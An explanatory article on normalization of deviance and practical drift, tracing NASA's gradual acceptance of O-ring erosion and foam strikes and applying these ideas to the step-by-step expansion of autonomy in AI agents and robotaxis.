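# Normalization of deviance and the gradual expansion of autonomy in AI agents and robotaxis

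## What does "normalization of deviance" mean, and how does autonomy grow in steps?

Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organization comes to accept departures from its own earlier safety standards as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the concept in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 even though booster rockets had come back damaged from earlier shuttle flights. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of thirty-three studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, and argues that AI companies are susceptible to it too.

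AI agents and robotaxis are natural places to look for normalization of deviance, because both usually gain autonomy in steps. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, pursues a goal over many steps by using a computer, for example to open files, run commands, fill in forms and send messages. A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with no human driver aboard. The companies behind these systems usually start with tight limits and relax them as they gain experience. A decision to relax a limit may rest on good evidence that the system can handle the change, or on little more than the absence of visible harm after the previous change. The two cases can feel much alike to people inside the company, and Vaughan's account offers a hypothesis about why.

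### Deviant outside, conforming inside

In an interview with Davies (1996), *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan described behaviour that outsiders regard as plainly deviant but that "can become normal and acceptable to people inside the organisation". The insiders do not feel that they are bending any rules. Vaughan (2006), in *NASA Revisited*, describes how the agency accepted one anomaly in the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the booster rockets, then more and more, until flights with damaged seals were routine. An anomaly here is a result that should not happen according to the design or the safety argument, whether or not it did harm.

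In that sequence, the seals deviated from what their designers had predicted, and the agency deviated from what most people would expect of an organization that had seen such damage by flying again without a permanent fix. Vaughan studies how a series of technical judgments about the seals became an established way of behaving.

Conduct can also be judged by outsiders or against the organization's own earlier standard, and the two do not always agree on what is deviant. Outsiders usually judge after an accident, when they already know the outcome. The organization's earlier standard was on record beforehand, so hindsight cannot distort it. Most agents and robotaxis have had no disaster, so the earlier standard is more useful for judging them.

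### Amoral calculation and rule-breaking

Vaughan originally chose *Challenger* as a case of organizational misconduct, as *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts. The presidential commission on the accident had described schedule pressure, suppressed warnings and broken rules, which fitted the "amoral calculator" model used by scholars of corporate crime. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* explains that managers in this model weigh what they would gain from a violation against the likely penalty. If the gain is larger, they go ahead, knowing that they are taking a risk, often with other people's safety.

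Some cases do look like this. Executives in a price-fixing case in the US electrical equipment industry admitted they had known their collusion was illegal, and Ford documents compared the cost of redesigning the Pinto with a monetary value for the lives that accidents would take. But there is little direct evidence of such calculation. Vaughan cites Grabosky, who analyzed 17 cases of misconduct by public bodies and found a careful weighing of costs and benefits in only two.

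The model did not fit the facts at NASA. Thirteen months into her project, Vaughan checked the three most controversial "rule violations" against the agency's own procedures and found that all of them complied. One misunderstanding concerned waivers. After serious O-ring damage in 1985, managers placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters, and the project manager then waived it before each remaining flight up to *Challenger*. Members of the commission took "waive" to mean "ignore". In NASA's procedures, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and managers had granted an exception.

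In ordinary rule-breaking, someone knowingly violates a rule, and an audit can catch that. But an audit of NASA's booster decisions would have found the signatures in order. This is why Barkett and colleagues warn that an AI developer could complete all its safety processes and still drift toward failure.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, rejects the comparison. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows they may die, whereas NASA's staff judged one launch at a time and did not see the danger that way. Vaughan worked for that board and wrote one of the report's chapters, so its agreement with her account is not independent confirmation.

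Whether managers are gambling or normalizing affects which remedies work. Heavier penalties may restrain a manager who is knowingly gambling, but they do little to deter one who sincerely believes the system is safe. The distinction also makes the hypothesis testable. If records showed that a robotaxi company's managers believed a new service area was unsafe and opened it anyway to beat a rival, that would be amoral calculation, not normalization of deviance. Vaughan allows that the calculator model may hold in many circumstances.

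Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who argued hardest against the *Challenger* launch, read Vaughan's manuscript and told her, "You make us sound like puppets." His objection has some force, because an explanation based on culture and structure leaves little room for the person who saw the danger and said so. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board took a middle position, holding that individuals remain accountable for what they do but that replacing them will not fix the organization's problems.

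### The three parts of Vaughan's explanation

Vaughan calls the first part the production of culture, in which a work group develops shared beliefs about risk. At NASA, the engineers and managers responsible for a component judged its risk themselves and passed a recommendation upward. When they found an anomaly, they treated it as a possible danger, analysed it, concluded that the component could tolerate it, and classed it as an acceptable risk. The first such conclusion set a numerical limit, and a safe flight afterwards made that limit a precedent. Later evidence seldom came in a form that could shake the belief that the risk was acceptable. In *System Effects*, Vaughan describes signals that were mixed, because clean flights followed a damaged one; weak, because the damage seemed to come from freak conditions; or routine, because damage occurred so often that it seemed to be part of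 the machine's predicted behaviour. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board likened the engineers' stock of accepted experience to an elastic waistband that stretched to fit ever larger departures from the original design.

Vaughan attributes the belief's survival through years of contrary evidence to the culture of production, a set of assumptions that came from outside the work group, from the engineering profession and from NASA's political position. Engineers learn to work with tight budgets, to trade cost against safety and to settle for a design that is good enough. NASA had won support for the shuttle by promising frequent and economical flights. The booster group had to satisfy the agency's old standards of technical rigour, its schedule and a growing mass of procedure all at once. In Vaughan's account, production pressure affects people's sense of which problems are serious before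 they make any deliberate choice. One booster manager told her that parachutes took up far more of the working day than the joints did, because a failed parachute meant an expensive booster at the bottom of the sea, while the joints "were just eroding O-rings". Following every rule also made people feel sure that they had done everything possible for safety.

Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" to explain why nobody outside the group stepped in. Division of labour, hierarchy and specialist knowledge can keep danger signals from the people who decide, even when nobody hides them. Everyone at NASA knew about the O-ring damage, but a sense of how serious it was did not get passed on. Vaughan found that in the agency's pre-launch review, thick packages of charts and day-long arguments at the lowest level shrank to two pages and ten minutes at the top, and the doubts and contradictory data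 were lost along the way. Reviewers could challenge only what the work group showed them. Outside safety panels were more independent, but they visited rarely and heard only about problems that NASA's engineers had already labelled serious. More paperwork did not help, because people with too much to read skip most of it.

Vaughan holds that none of the three would have been enough alone. Barkett and colleagues adapt her account to AI developers using four mechanisms. They keep production pressure and structural secrecy, and add false assurance from past success and the erosion of independent oversight. Their list is easier to check from outside a company, but it gives less attention to the honest, technically argued beliefs of the people closest to the work, which are the hardest part of Vaughan's account for outsiders to see.

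### Practical drift

In Vaughan's case, the organization officially changed its standard through analyses, reviews and signatures. Daily practice can also gradually depart from a written rule that does not change. In *Friendly Fire*, Scott Snook, a US Army officer, calls this practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". He drew the idea from an accident in April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Nearly two years of investigation found no culprit. ISHN's *Catch the invisible drift* summarizes Snook's theory: people on the spot adjust a plan because they do not or cannot follow it, and the adjustments become the way the work is done. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, puts some of the blame on the rules, since behaviour tends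 to loosen where procedures are too tight.

Snook's and Vaughan's ideas are easy to confuse. Barkett and colleagues present the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a case of normalized deviance, but their account is much closer to Snook's idea than to Vaughan's. They mostly describe operators handling minor faults through informal workarounds until actual practice differed greatly from formal procedure.

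The two forms leave different evidence. Suppose a company's policy requires a person to approve every command an AI agent runs. If the company rewrites the policy so that most commands need no approval, there will be a document with a date and perhaps a reason. If the policy stays the same but staff click "approve" without reading, only logs or direct observation will show the change. Likewise, a robotaxi company may formally reclassify a kind of braking fault as tolerable, or its test drivers may stop watching the road as closely as their instructions require. One form can also lead to the other, when managers notice that nobody follows a rule and change it to match the practice.

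### How autonomy widens

A system's operating envelope is the stated conditions and permissions within which it may act. For a robotaxi, engineers call this the operational design domain, which covers the streets, speeds, hours and weather in which the car may drive itself. For an agent, it covers the files, accounts and tools the agent can access and the actions that need a person's consent. Autonomy expands when a system may act in more places, take more kinds of action, or act with less human checking.

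The most visible change is that a system operates in more places. A robotaxi service that has kept to city streets starts to use freeways, and an agent that has worked only in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, gets access to a company's live systems. A system can also be allowed to do more in the same places. A robotaxi that used to stop behind a blocked lane and wait for remote help may now cross the centre line to get past, and an agent that could only read a user's email may now send it. A robotaxi company removes a human check when it takes out the safety driver, the employee who sits at the wheel ready to take over. A user does the same by switching an agent to auto-approve, a setting that lets it act without a person approving each action.

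A long record from before a step in autonomy is often weaker evidence about what comes after it than its length suggests. A million miles with a safety driver reflect what the car and the driver did together, including every mistake the driver caught. An agent's clean record at reading email is no evidence of what it would send. Steps also compound, so the same auto-approve setting that is a small convenience in a sandbox gives an agent much more power on a live system.

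People were expanding machines' authority in steps before AI agents or robotaxis existed. Barkett and colleagues describe how this happened with MCAS, flight software on the Boeing 737 MAX that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. Boeing first designed it as a minor system for rare moments when the nose pitched steeply upward. During development, the company widened the software's authority and let it rely on a single sensor, and each change came with an assessment that it was acceptable. Faulty sensor data later caused the software to force down two airliners, in 2018 and 2019.

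Expanding autonomy is not in itself deviant. A company keeps to its standard if it announces at the start what evidence it will need before removing the safety driver, and removes the driver only after gathering that evidence.

### The need for an earlier standard

Vaughan's concept therefore applies only where there was a standard to depart from. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noted that the shuttle's original design allowed for neither poorly sealing booster joints nor strikes by foam debris, the fault that destroyed *Columbia*, so each occurrence violated the specifications. Even this standard was less clear-cut than it sounds, because NASA expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles and budgeted for replacing them from the outset. That made it easy to treat foam strikes as a maintenance issue.

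Without this condition, the concept applies too broadly. Vaughan suggests that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is "part of all change", including change in marriages, political ideologies and space agencies. If so, finding that a company has gradually accepted anomalies shows only that the company has changed.

Young technologies often lack a settled standard. Barkett and colleagues argue that industry practice then becomes the baseline, and conduct that would count as deviant in a mature field becomes the norm. They add that an engineer can measure how far an O-ring has eroded, but it is often unclear whether an AI system's odd behaviour is an anomaly at all. Anomalies are somewhat easier to identify with robotaxis, because collisions and traffic violations are definite events that anyone can count.

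The standard can be new or apply to only one company. It could be a permit condition, a published safety policy, a list of release criteria or an agent's original default permissions, as long as someone set it before the step in question. Whether a later revision reflects learning or drift depends on the evidence behind it. If a company never wrote down a limit, it can't fairly be accused of normalizing deviance, but it can be criticized for expanding the system's autonomy without first deciding what would be too far.

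## How did NASA come to accept O-ring damage and foam strikes?

O-ring damage and foam strikes both violated the shuttle's original specifications, but by the time of each accident, engineers and managers had come to treat them as a normal part of flight. The records of two official inquiries are detailed enough to trace this change decision by decision.

### The booster joint

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was a stack of steel cylinders packed with fuel. Where two cylinders met, the rim of one fit into a groove in the other, and two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint to close the gap. Putty on the inside shielded the rubber from burning gas. At ignition, the rising pressure was supposed to push the putty outward, compress the air behind it and drive the first O-ring, the primary, into the gap. The secondary O-ring was a backup.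 Crews assembled some of these joints, called field joints, at the launch site. Another joint connected the nozzle to the booster.

The Rogers Commission, the presidential panel that investigated the Challenger accident, traced the O-ring problem to a 1977 test, four years before the first shuttle flight. Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had calculated that pressure would squeeze the joint shut. But when engineers pressurized a case with water to about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, the joint opened by as much as 0.052 inch. Thiokol's engineers did not expect this to cause serious problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He drafted two more memos in 1978 and 1979 for his branch chief to sign, and the commission found no reply to either.

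The first departure from the design came before any shuttle had flown. In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R". The R meant the part had a backup, but NASA acknowledged in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary O-ring would seal once the joint had opened.

### How the limits moved

After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eaten 0.053 inch into a primary O-ring. The standard then allowed no erosion. Nobody raised the damage at any level of the review for the next launch, and Marshall did not enter it in its system for tracking problems. Thiokol investigated and blamed small holes in the putty, which focused the gas into jets. By early 1984 the company had calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and had found in the laboratory that a ring with 0.095 inch cut away still sealed. A numerical limit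 with a margin of about 5 percent had replaced the standard of no erosion.

Tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that the secondary ring, the joint's backup, stopped working once the motor reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure. In December they changed the joint's rating from "Criticality 1R" to "Criticality 1", meaning that its failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required systems of this kind to survive one failure, so the program needed a waiver to keep flying. Headquarters approved one in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Two officials told the commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Michael Weeks, who signed it, denied this and said that people had regarded the booster as "one of the least worrisome things" in the program.

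Although NASA had formally accepted a joint with only one dependable seal, many managers still assumed it had two. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program at the time, testified that he had expected the secondary ring to work except when the parts fit together badly. Some Thiokol and Marshall documents carried the old 1R rating long after the change. Because of this confusion, people could excuse doubts about the secondary ring because the primary would hold, and excuse damage to the primary because the secondary was behind it.

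### One flight through Vaughan's cycle

Vaughan found that NASA repeatedly went through the same five steps when making decisions about the joint: a signal of danger, an official acknowledgment of it, a review of the evidence, an official decision to accept the risk, and a launch. The February 1984 shuttle flight is a clear example.

The warning sign was erosion of two primary O-rings, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint. Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall opened a record to track the erosion. Reviewers compared the damage with the 0.090-inch and 0.095-inch figures. Keith Coates, an engineer at Marshall, complained that Thiokol had not justified its confidence in a damaged ring. George Morefield, chief engineer at another contractor, thought the joint was more likely to fail than the one on the Titan, the Air Force rocket whose joint design Thiokol had borrowed. But in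 March Marshall recorded that the erosion was "not a constraint to future launches", and the top-level review approved the next flight while "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". That flight launched on April 6 and returned with another eroded ring.

The decision led to drift because it was later used as a precedent. In February 1985, after a flight with worse damage, the review for the April 1984 flight was cited in a chart for senior managers to justify the risk. The baseline had shifted from a joint that gas never reached to whatever damage the last review had accepted.

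The 1981 erosion fits Vaughan's five-step cycle less well, because there was no official acknowledgment before the next launch. The steps describe the established routine more accurately than they describe how it began.

One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more frequent. Before launch, technicians blew air between the two O-rings to check that they sealed. At low pressure, the putty could hide a leaky ring, so NASA raised the pressure, but the stronger blast punched more holes in the putty. The commission counted one damaged field joint in the nine flights before the pressure went up to 200 pounds per square inch in early 1984. After that, more than half the missions had erosion or leakage in a field joint. Engineers at Thiokol and Marshall knew about the side effect and accepted it because they needed to know that the ring could seal. Their decision was defensible, but the side effect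 also gave them a familiar explanation for damage that might have had other causes.

### Cold weather and the launch constraint

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest launch at that point. Hot gas got past the primary ring in two field joints, and for the first time heat reached a secondary ring. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, said the grease between the rings had turned black "just like coal".

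Until then, reviewers had accepted that a primary ring might erode as long as it held back the gas. Thiokol now told Marshall that cold made leakage more likely and that the next flight might behave the same way, but that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". It described the cold snap as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Marshall's project office heard an 18-page briefing on this, but headquarters saw only one page, which didn't mention temperature and described the risk as acceptable because the exposure was brief and there was a second ring. Reviewers now accepted some gas passing the primary ring because there was a backup, even though NASA had officially stopped relying on that backup two years earlier.

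Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the metal around it moves away. The ring kept contact at 100°F but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. Thiokol estimated that the booster's secondary ring could be relied on to seal only during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition.

Thiokol found worse damage in June 1985, when it took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight. The primary ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch to erosion, nearly twice the supposed maximum. The secondary ring had held but had also eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, responded by imposing the launch constraint that he then waived for six flights in a row.

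Mulloy justified flying by arguing that the leak check on that joint had used too little pressure and missed a faulty ring, so a stronger check would solve the problem. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, pointed out that if the analysis had been wrong about the nozzle joint, the similar analysis of the field joints was suspect too, yet Mulloy had put no constraint on those. NASA had loosened its working standard again and could now keep flying after a primary ring had failed completely, provided that later joints passed the stronger check.

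In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of O-ring erosion. They called the poor backup seal in the field joints "most critical" and urged faster work on a fix, but advised that flights could continue in the meantime. The commission concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require action before the next flight. A Thiokol task force was working on new designs, but it had so little support that in October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!"

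The waivers at least made someone look at the joint before each flight, but that safeguard failed too. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. Thiokol's Brian Russell proposed closing the joint problem while the task force was still trying to solve it. Asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, Marshall staff marked the problem closed, an entry Mulloy later called a mistake. *Challenger* launched on January 28 with neither a constraint nor a waiver in its review file.

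### The night before the launch

On January 27 forecasters expected temperatures as low as 22°F overnight and about 26°F at launch time. That evening Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation not to launch with O-rings colder than 53°F.

Even this cautious limit came from the shifted baseline, since the flight at 53°F had the worst leakage yet seen in a field joint. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, appealed to an older standard, the motor's official qualification range, which he understood to be 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy answered that the range referred to the average temperature of the fuel, which was still about 55°F. McDonald told the commission that he had called this "asinine", because so much fuel would barely cool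 even if the outside of the rocket spent hours at 100 below zero.

The engineers had limited data. Boisjoly could not quantify the danger, and someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked too. The participants also compared temperatures only among flights that had suffered damage, and those were spread across the whole range. The commission later included the undamaged flights, which nobody at NASA or Thiokol had done before the launch, and found three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or warmer and damage on all four flights at 63°F or colder.

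George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over the company's objection. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that it might ground the shuttle until April. Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they could see that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his position, and the company recommended launching. Nobody spoke when a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed.

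Normally a contractor had to show NASA that its hardware was ready to fly, but that night the burden of proof was reversed. "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," Lund told the commission, and he said he had not noticed the reversal until days later. The engineers could not have proved that. Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearings that five of the joints did not fail the next morning, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong. Under the usual rule, the same inconclusive data would have been a reason to wait.

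Marshall's managers considered the matter settled at their own level. At about 11:30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, to warn him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters, but he did not mention the O-rings. The launch director, Gene Thomas, later testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known about the 53°F recommendation. The commission noted with surprise that no one had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

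### A "safety factor of three"

Thiokol's final case for launching included the claim that the primary O-ring could survive erosion three times as deep as the worst so far. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman objected to treating partial erosion as a safety margin. He used the example of a bridge, which engineers build to carry more than its expected load in case the load is heavier, or the steel weaker, than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. The design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Likewise, the O-rings "were not designed to erode", and erosion was a clue that something was wrong.

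He allowed that earlier successes might count as evidence of safety if engineers completely understood the damage, but here they did not. Their formula for erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data, with some points at twice the predicted value and others at half. That scatter alone made it reasonable to expect some erosion twice as deep as the formula predicted. Nobody could predict the strength of a gas jet either, because it depended on the holes in the putty.

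Feynman found that NASA had similarly loosened its standards for the shuttle's main engines, where turbine blades were cracking. NASA at first let a part run for only half as long as test samples had run without failure, and civil aviation regulators counted any crack as a failure. Later NASA set the limit for the blades at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which cracks had already appeared. Officials then argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, which made cracks a maintenance problem. Feynman conceded that they might be right about the blades. NASA came to accept foam strikes in a similar way.

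### Foam becomes a maintenance matter

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external fuel tank to stop ice from forming. The original specifications barred the tank from shedding debris from its critical areas, because parts of the shuttle's heat shield were so delicate that a thumbnail could mark them. *Columbia* did not meet that standard on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, and NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles because of debris damage.

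The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with available images. On average, a shuttle returned with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across, and the board thought foam had probably caused most of them. Some of the largest pieces came from the left bipod ramp, a block of foam shaped by hand near where the shuttle attached to the tank. Foam came off this ramp on about one in ten of the flights with good enough pictures. NASA had overlooked two of the seven known cases until the board asked it to check its old images.

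| Launch | What happened | How NASA treated it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece came off the ramp | In-flight anomaly, closed after tile repairs, with no mention of correcting the foam loss |
| January 1990 | The ramp lost foam again; 111 hits on the shuttle's underside | In-flight anomaly, closed after engineers made vent holes in nearby foam |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off and left the largest area of tile damage to date | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
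| April 1993 | Foam from other parts of the tank damaged a large area of tile | "In-family" |
| November 1997 | 308 hits, from foam on a different part of the tank | In-flight anomaly, open through nine test flights, then closed with shedding at an "acceptable level" |
| October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp gouged a booster's insulation | An "action", with a deadline after the next launch |

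The O-ring standard had shifted mostly through changes in numbers, while the foam standard shifted through changes in how NASA labelled the damage. NASA had to solve any problem labelled an "in-flight anomaly", or show that it was harmless, before the next launch. In 1990 reviewers began to call foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning a matter of repair work between flights. Another label, "in-family", meant that a problem was familiar and that engineers had analysed and understood it. Foam loss was familiar, but NASA did not understand why it happened, and tests after the accident ruled out what had been a leading explanation.

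After the 1997 flight, NASA thinned the foam on the affected panels and added vent holes, testing the changes over nine missions. The board judged that this only brought shedding back to its earlier level, but the work shows that NASA was still treating foam loss as a problem.

The October 2002 decision was more damaging. A photographic team recommended classifying the strike as an in-flight anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier loss of foam from the ramp that it knew about. Managers instead assigned the tank office an "action" to find the cause, and the due date slipped until after *Columbia*'s planned return. They were also trying to protect a tight schedule for building the International Space Station, which the board thought influenced their decision.

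At the review for the next flight, the tank office argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the chance of another loss was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The board observed that it would have been just as accurate to say the chance was as high as before. The presentation also wrongly stated that the ramp's design had not changed. Because the October strike was only an "action", the rules did not require discussing it at *Columbia*'s own review, and the review documents did not cover it.

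*Columbia* launched on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later a piece of the foam ramp hit its left wing. Engineers wanted images to assess the damage but did not get them. According to the board, managers declined to request pictures of the shuttle in orbit or to have the crew inspect it, because they believed foam could not seriously damage the vehicle and they wanted to stay on schedule.

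NASA had handled an earlier strike differently. In 1988, after debris from a booster hit *Atlantis*, mission control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera on the shuttle's robotic arm. The strike had knocked off a whole tile, and the commander later said that a thick aluminium plate underneath may have been all that prevented a burn-through. *Columbia* carried no robotic arm in 2003, which made an inspection harder, but managers could still have asked for outside images.

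### Misconduct or mistake?

The main dispute over Vaughan's reading is about what the managers believed and how much weight to give the night before the *Challenger* launch. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticized Marshall for trying to contain serious problems instead of reporting them upward. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarizes the charge that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and failed to tell their superiors or act in time.

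Testimony from Boisjoly and McDonald supports this view. Boisjoly said he felt management was "under a lot of pressure to launch", and that no engineer in the room had spoken in favour of launching. McDonald recalled telling Mulloy and another NASA manager that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's qualified range. Vaughan's account relies heavily on warnings that were weak or ambiguous when people received them, but McDonald's warning was strong and clear.

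Vaughan replies that the commission misread NASA's procedures, as it did with the word "waive". She told Davies that she had relied first on documents from before the accident, because hindsight would distort interviews about such a public disaster. She also said that the hearings had included too few working engineers. In Astronomy, she says the managers did not argue for a launch "they knew was risky" and were as surprised as everyone else. The same article says government inquiries found no misconduct and no broken rules, but that is Vaughan's conclusion, and the commission's findings suggest the opposite.

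Some of the testimony supports her. Boisjoly had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions, by which he meant "within the data base we had". That database already included eroded rings and leaking gas, so the strongest opponent of the launch had accepted much of the earlier drift and was resisting one more step.

Other evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. In July 1985, six months before the launch, Boisjoly sent Lund a memo warning that a failed field joint could mean "loss of human life", and Lund was one of the people who approved the launch. The commission also cited a NASA requirement to report launch constraints to the program office above Marshall, but managers in that office apparently never learned of this one. If the commission read that requirement correctly, the paperwork was less orderly than Vaughan's account suggests. Her explanation is most convincing for the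 gradual acceptance of erosion over the years, but pressure from a customer explains at least as much of what happened on the final night.

Before Vaughan's book, many social scientists favored a third explanation, groupthink, which is the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts for the sake of harmony. Groupthink explains the silence at the end of the teleconference, but not the hours of open argument before it.

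The evidence from *Columbia* is mixed on whether managers believed that foam strikes were safe. While the shuttle was in orbit, Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, reviewed the rationale for continuing to fly after the October 2002 foam strike. "Rationale was lousy then and still is," she wrote to the shuttle program manager. Both had attended the review that accepted the rationale, and the board found that neither had questioned it there. This does not look like sincere confidence in a technical argument. But most of Ham's questions about foam that month were about whether it would delay the next launch, which would be strange if she believed the crew in orbit was in danger.

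## Why does each small step look reasonable?

People who review a proposed change usually compare it with current practice, which is familiar and has not yet hurt anyone. If they approve the change, it becomes current practice, and the next proposal is compared with it. NASA came to fly with eroded seals in this way, although no single review approved the entire departure from the original practice.

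### A baseline that moves

Suppose a standard tolerates an amount T₀ of some fault, and each review tolerates a fraction g more than the last one did. After n reviews, the tolerance has grown to

T₀(1 + g)ⁿ

If each review raises the tolerance by 20%, it is more than double the original after the fourth review and about 6.2 times the original after the tenth. The tenth group of reviewers sees a 20% increase, just as the first did. They will notice the sixfold increase only if someone compares the latest proposal with the original standard.

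Compounding explains only part of this growth. If each step added 20% of the original amount, ten steps would still triple the tolerance. More frequent reviews also speed up the growth. With compounding steps of 5%, the tolerance doubles in 15 reviews, which takes 15 years for an organization that reviews its standard annually and less than four months for a company that changes its software every week.

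Real standards are rarely this simple. NASA's original tolerance for O-ring erosion was zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. Accepting damage for the first time was therefore a different kind of decision from the later ones, because it replaced a ban with a question about how much damage was too much. Many steps in autonomy also lack a common scale. Nobody can say what percentage separates an agent that reads email from one that sends it, so people have to judge whether the step is small, and those judging will often be the ones who want to take it.

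Even a sixfold increase may be justified if tests before each review showed that a part could withstand more than its designers had assumed.

### What a run of successes proves

*Challenger* was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, after 24 flights had come home safely. If every flight had carried a 4% risk of disaster, or one in 25, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, or about 38%.

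Safe flights are evidence of safety, though often weak evidence. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If someone starts out thinking the risk of disaster per flight is equally likely to be 1 in 25 or 1 in 1,000, then after 24 safe flights they should think there is about a 72% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. That still leaves about a 28% chance that it is 1 in 25, which would make the program very dangerous.

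At the usual 95% confidence level, 24 safe flights rule out only risks above about 12% per flight. Showing that the risk was below 4% would take 74 safe flights, and showing that it was below 1 in 1,000 would take nearly 3,000. NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after four flights, according to *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice*, a Los Angeles Times article published before flights resumed in 1988. A shuttle with a 4% risk per flight would complete four flights safely 85% of the time.

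Small risks add up across parts as well as across flights. According to the same article, the shuttle had 1,232 parts whose failure could end a mission. If each had a 1-in-100,000 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the risk to the mission would be 1.22%. Every team could truthfully report that its own part was extremely unlikely to fail, yet the mission's total risk would be higher than most passengers would accept.

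These calculations assume that risk stays the same from one flight to the next, but freezing weather raised the risk for *Challenger*. AI developers face the same problem whenever they release a new model. Barkett and colleagues argue that after each generation is deployed without catastrophe, people expand what they regard as safe for the next one, even though it is more capable. The earlier model's record may still be informative if the two models are alike, but someone has to show that they are.

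### Fine-tuning until something breaks

*Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* (1988), by the organization theorists William Starbuck and Frances Milliken, describes three views of how one success affects the odds of the next. People may think the odds stay the same, as with a fair coin. They may think the odds fall, because success makes people careless while failure prompts repairs. Or they may think the odds rise, because success shows that the organization knows what it is doing. Starbuck and Milliken thought that people at NASA had come to act on the third view as safe flights accumulated.

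This kind of confidence gives an organization a reason to economize, and a safety margin is an obvious place to save because on most days nothing seems to depend on it. Managers trim an inspection or push a component a little harder, nothing breaks, and the margin seems to have been larger than necessary. They are in effect experimenting on their own system, but the experiments give little warning of where the limit is, so the trimming can continue until a failure reveals it.

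Starbuck and Milliken also saw an ongoing conflict between engineers, who are trained to build in safety margins, and managers, whose job includes removing waste. Both are doing their jobs. On this view, when a Thiokol executive told Robert Lund to put on his management hat the night before the *Challenger* launch, he was asking Lund to change sides in an ordinary disagreement, even though lives were at stake that night.

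Engineers also use fine-tuning to make aircraft lighter and factories cheaper, usually without disaster. The theory explains why an organization that has had only successes may keep cutting, but observers can't use it to predict which cut will cause a disaster.

### Pressure toward a boundary nobody can see

Working practices can also become more dangerous without anyone drawing a lesson from success. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) proposes a model in which people have some freedom in how they do a job, within three boundaries beyond which the organization goes broke, the workload becomes unbearable, or the work becomes unsafe.

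Within this space people constantly try small variations, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, so the variations that survive tend to move practice away from the economic and workload boundaries and toward the safety boundary. People feel cost and effort every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it.

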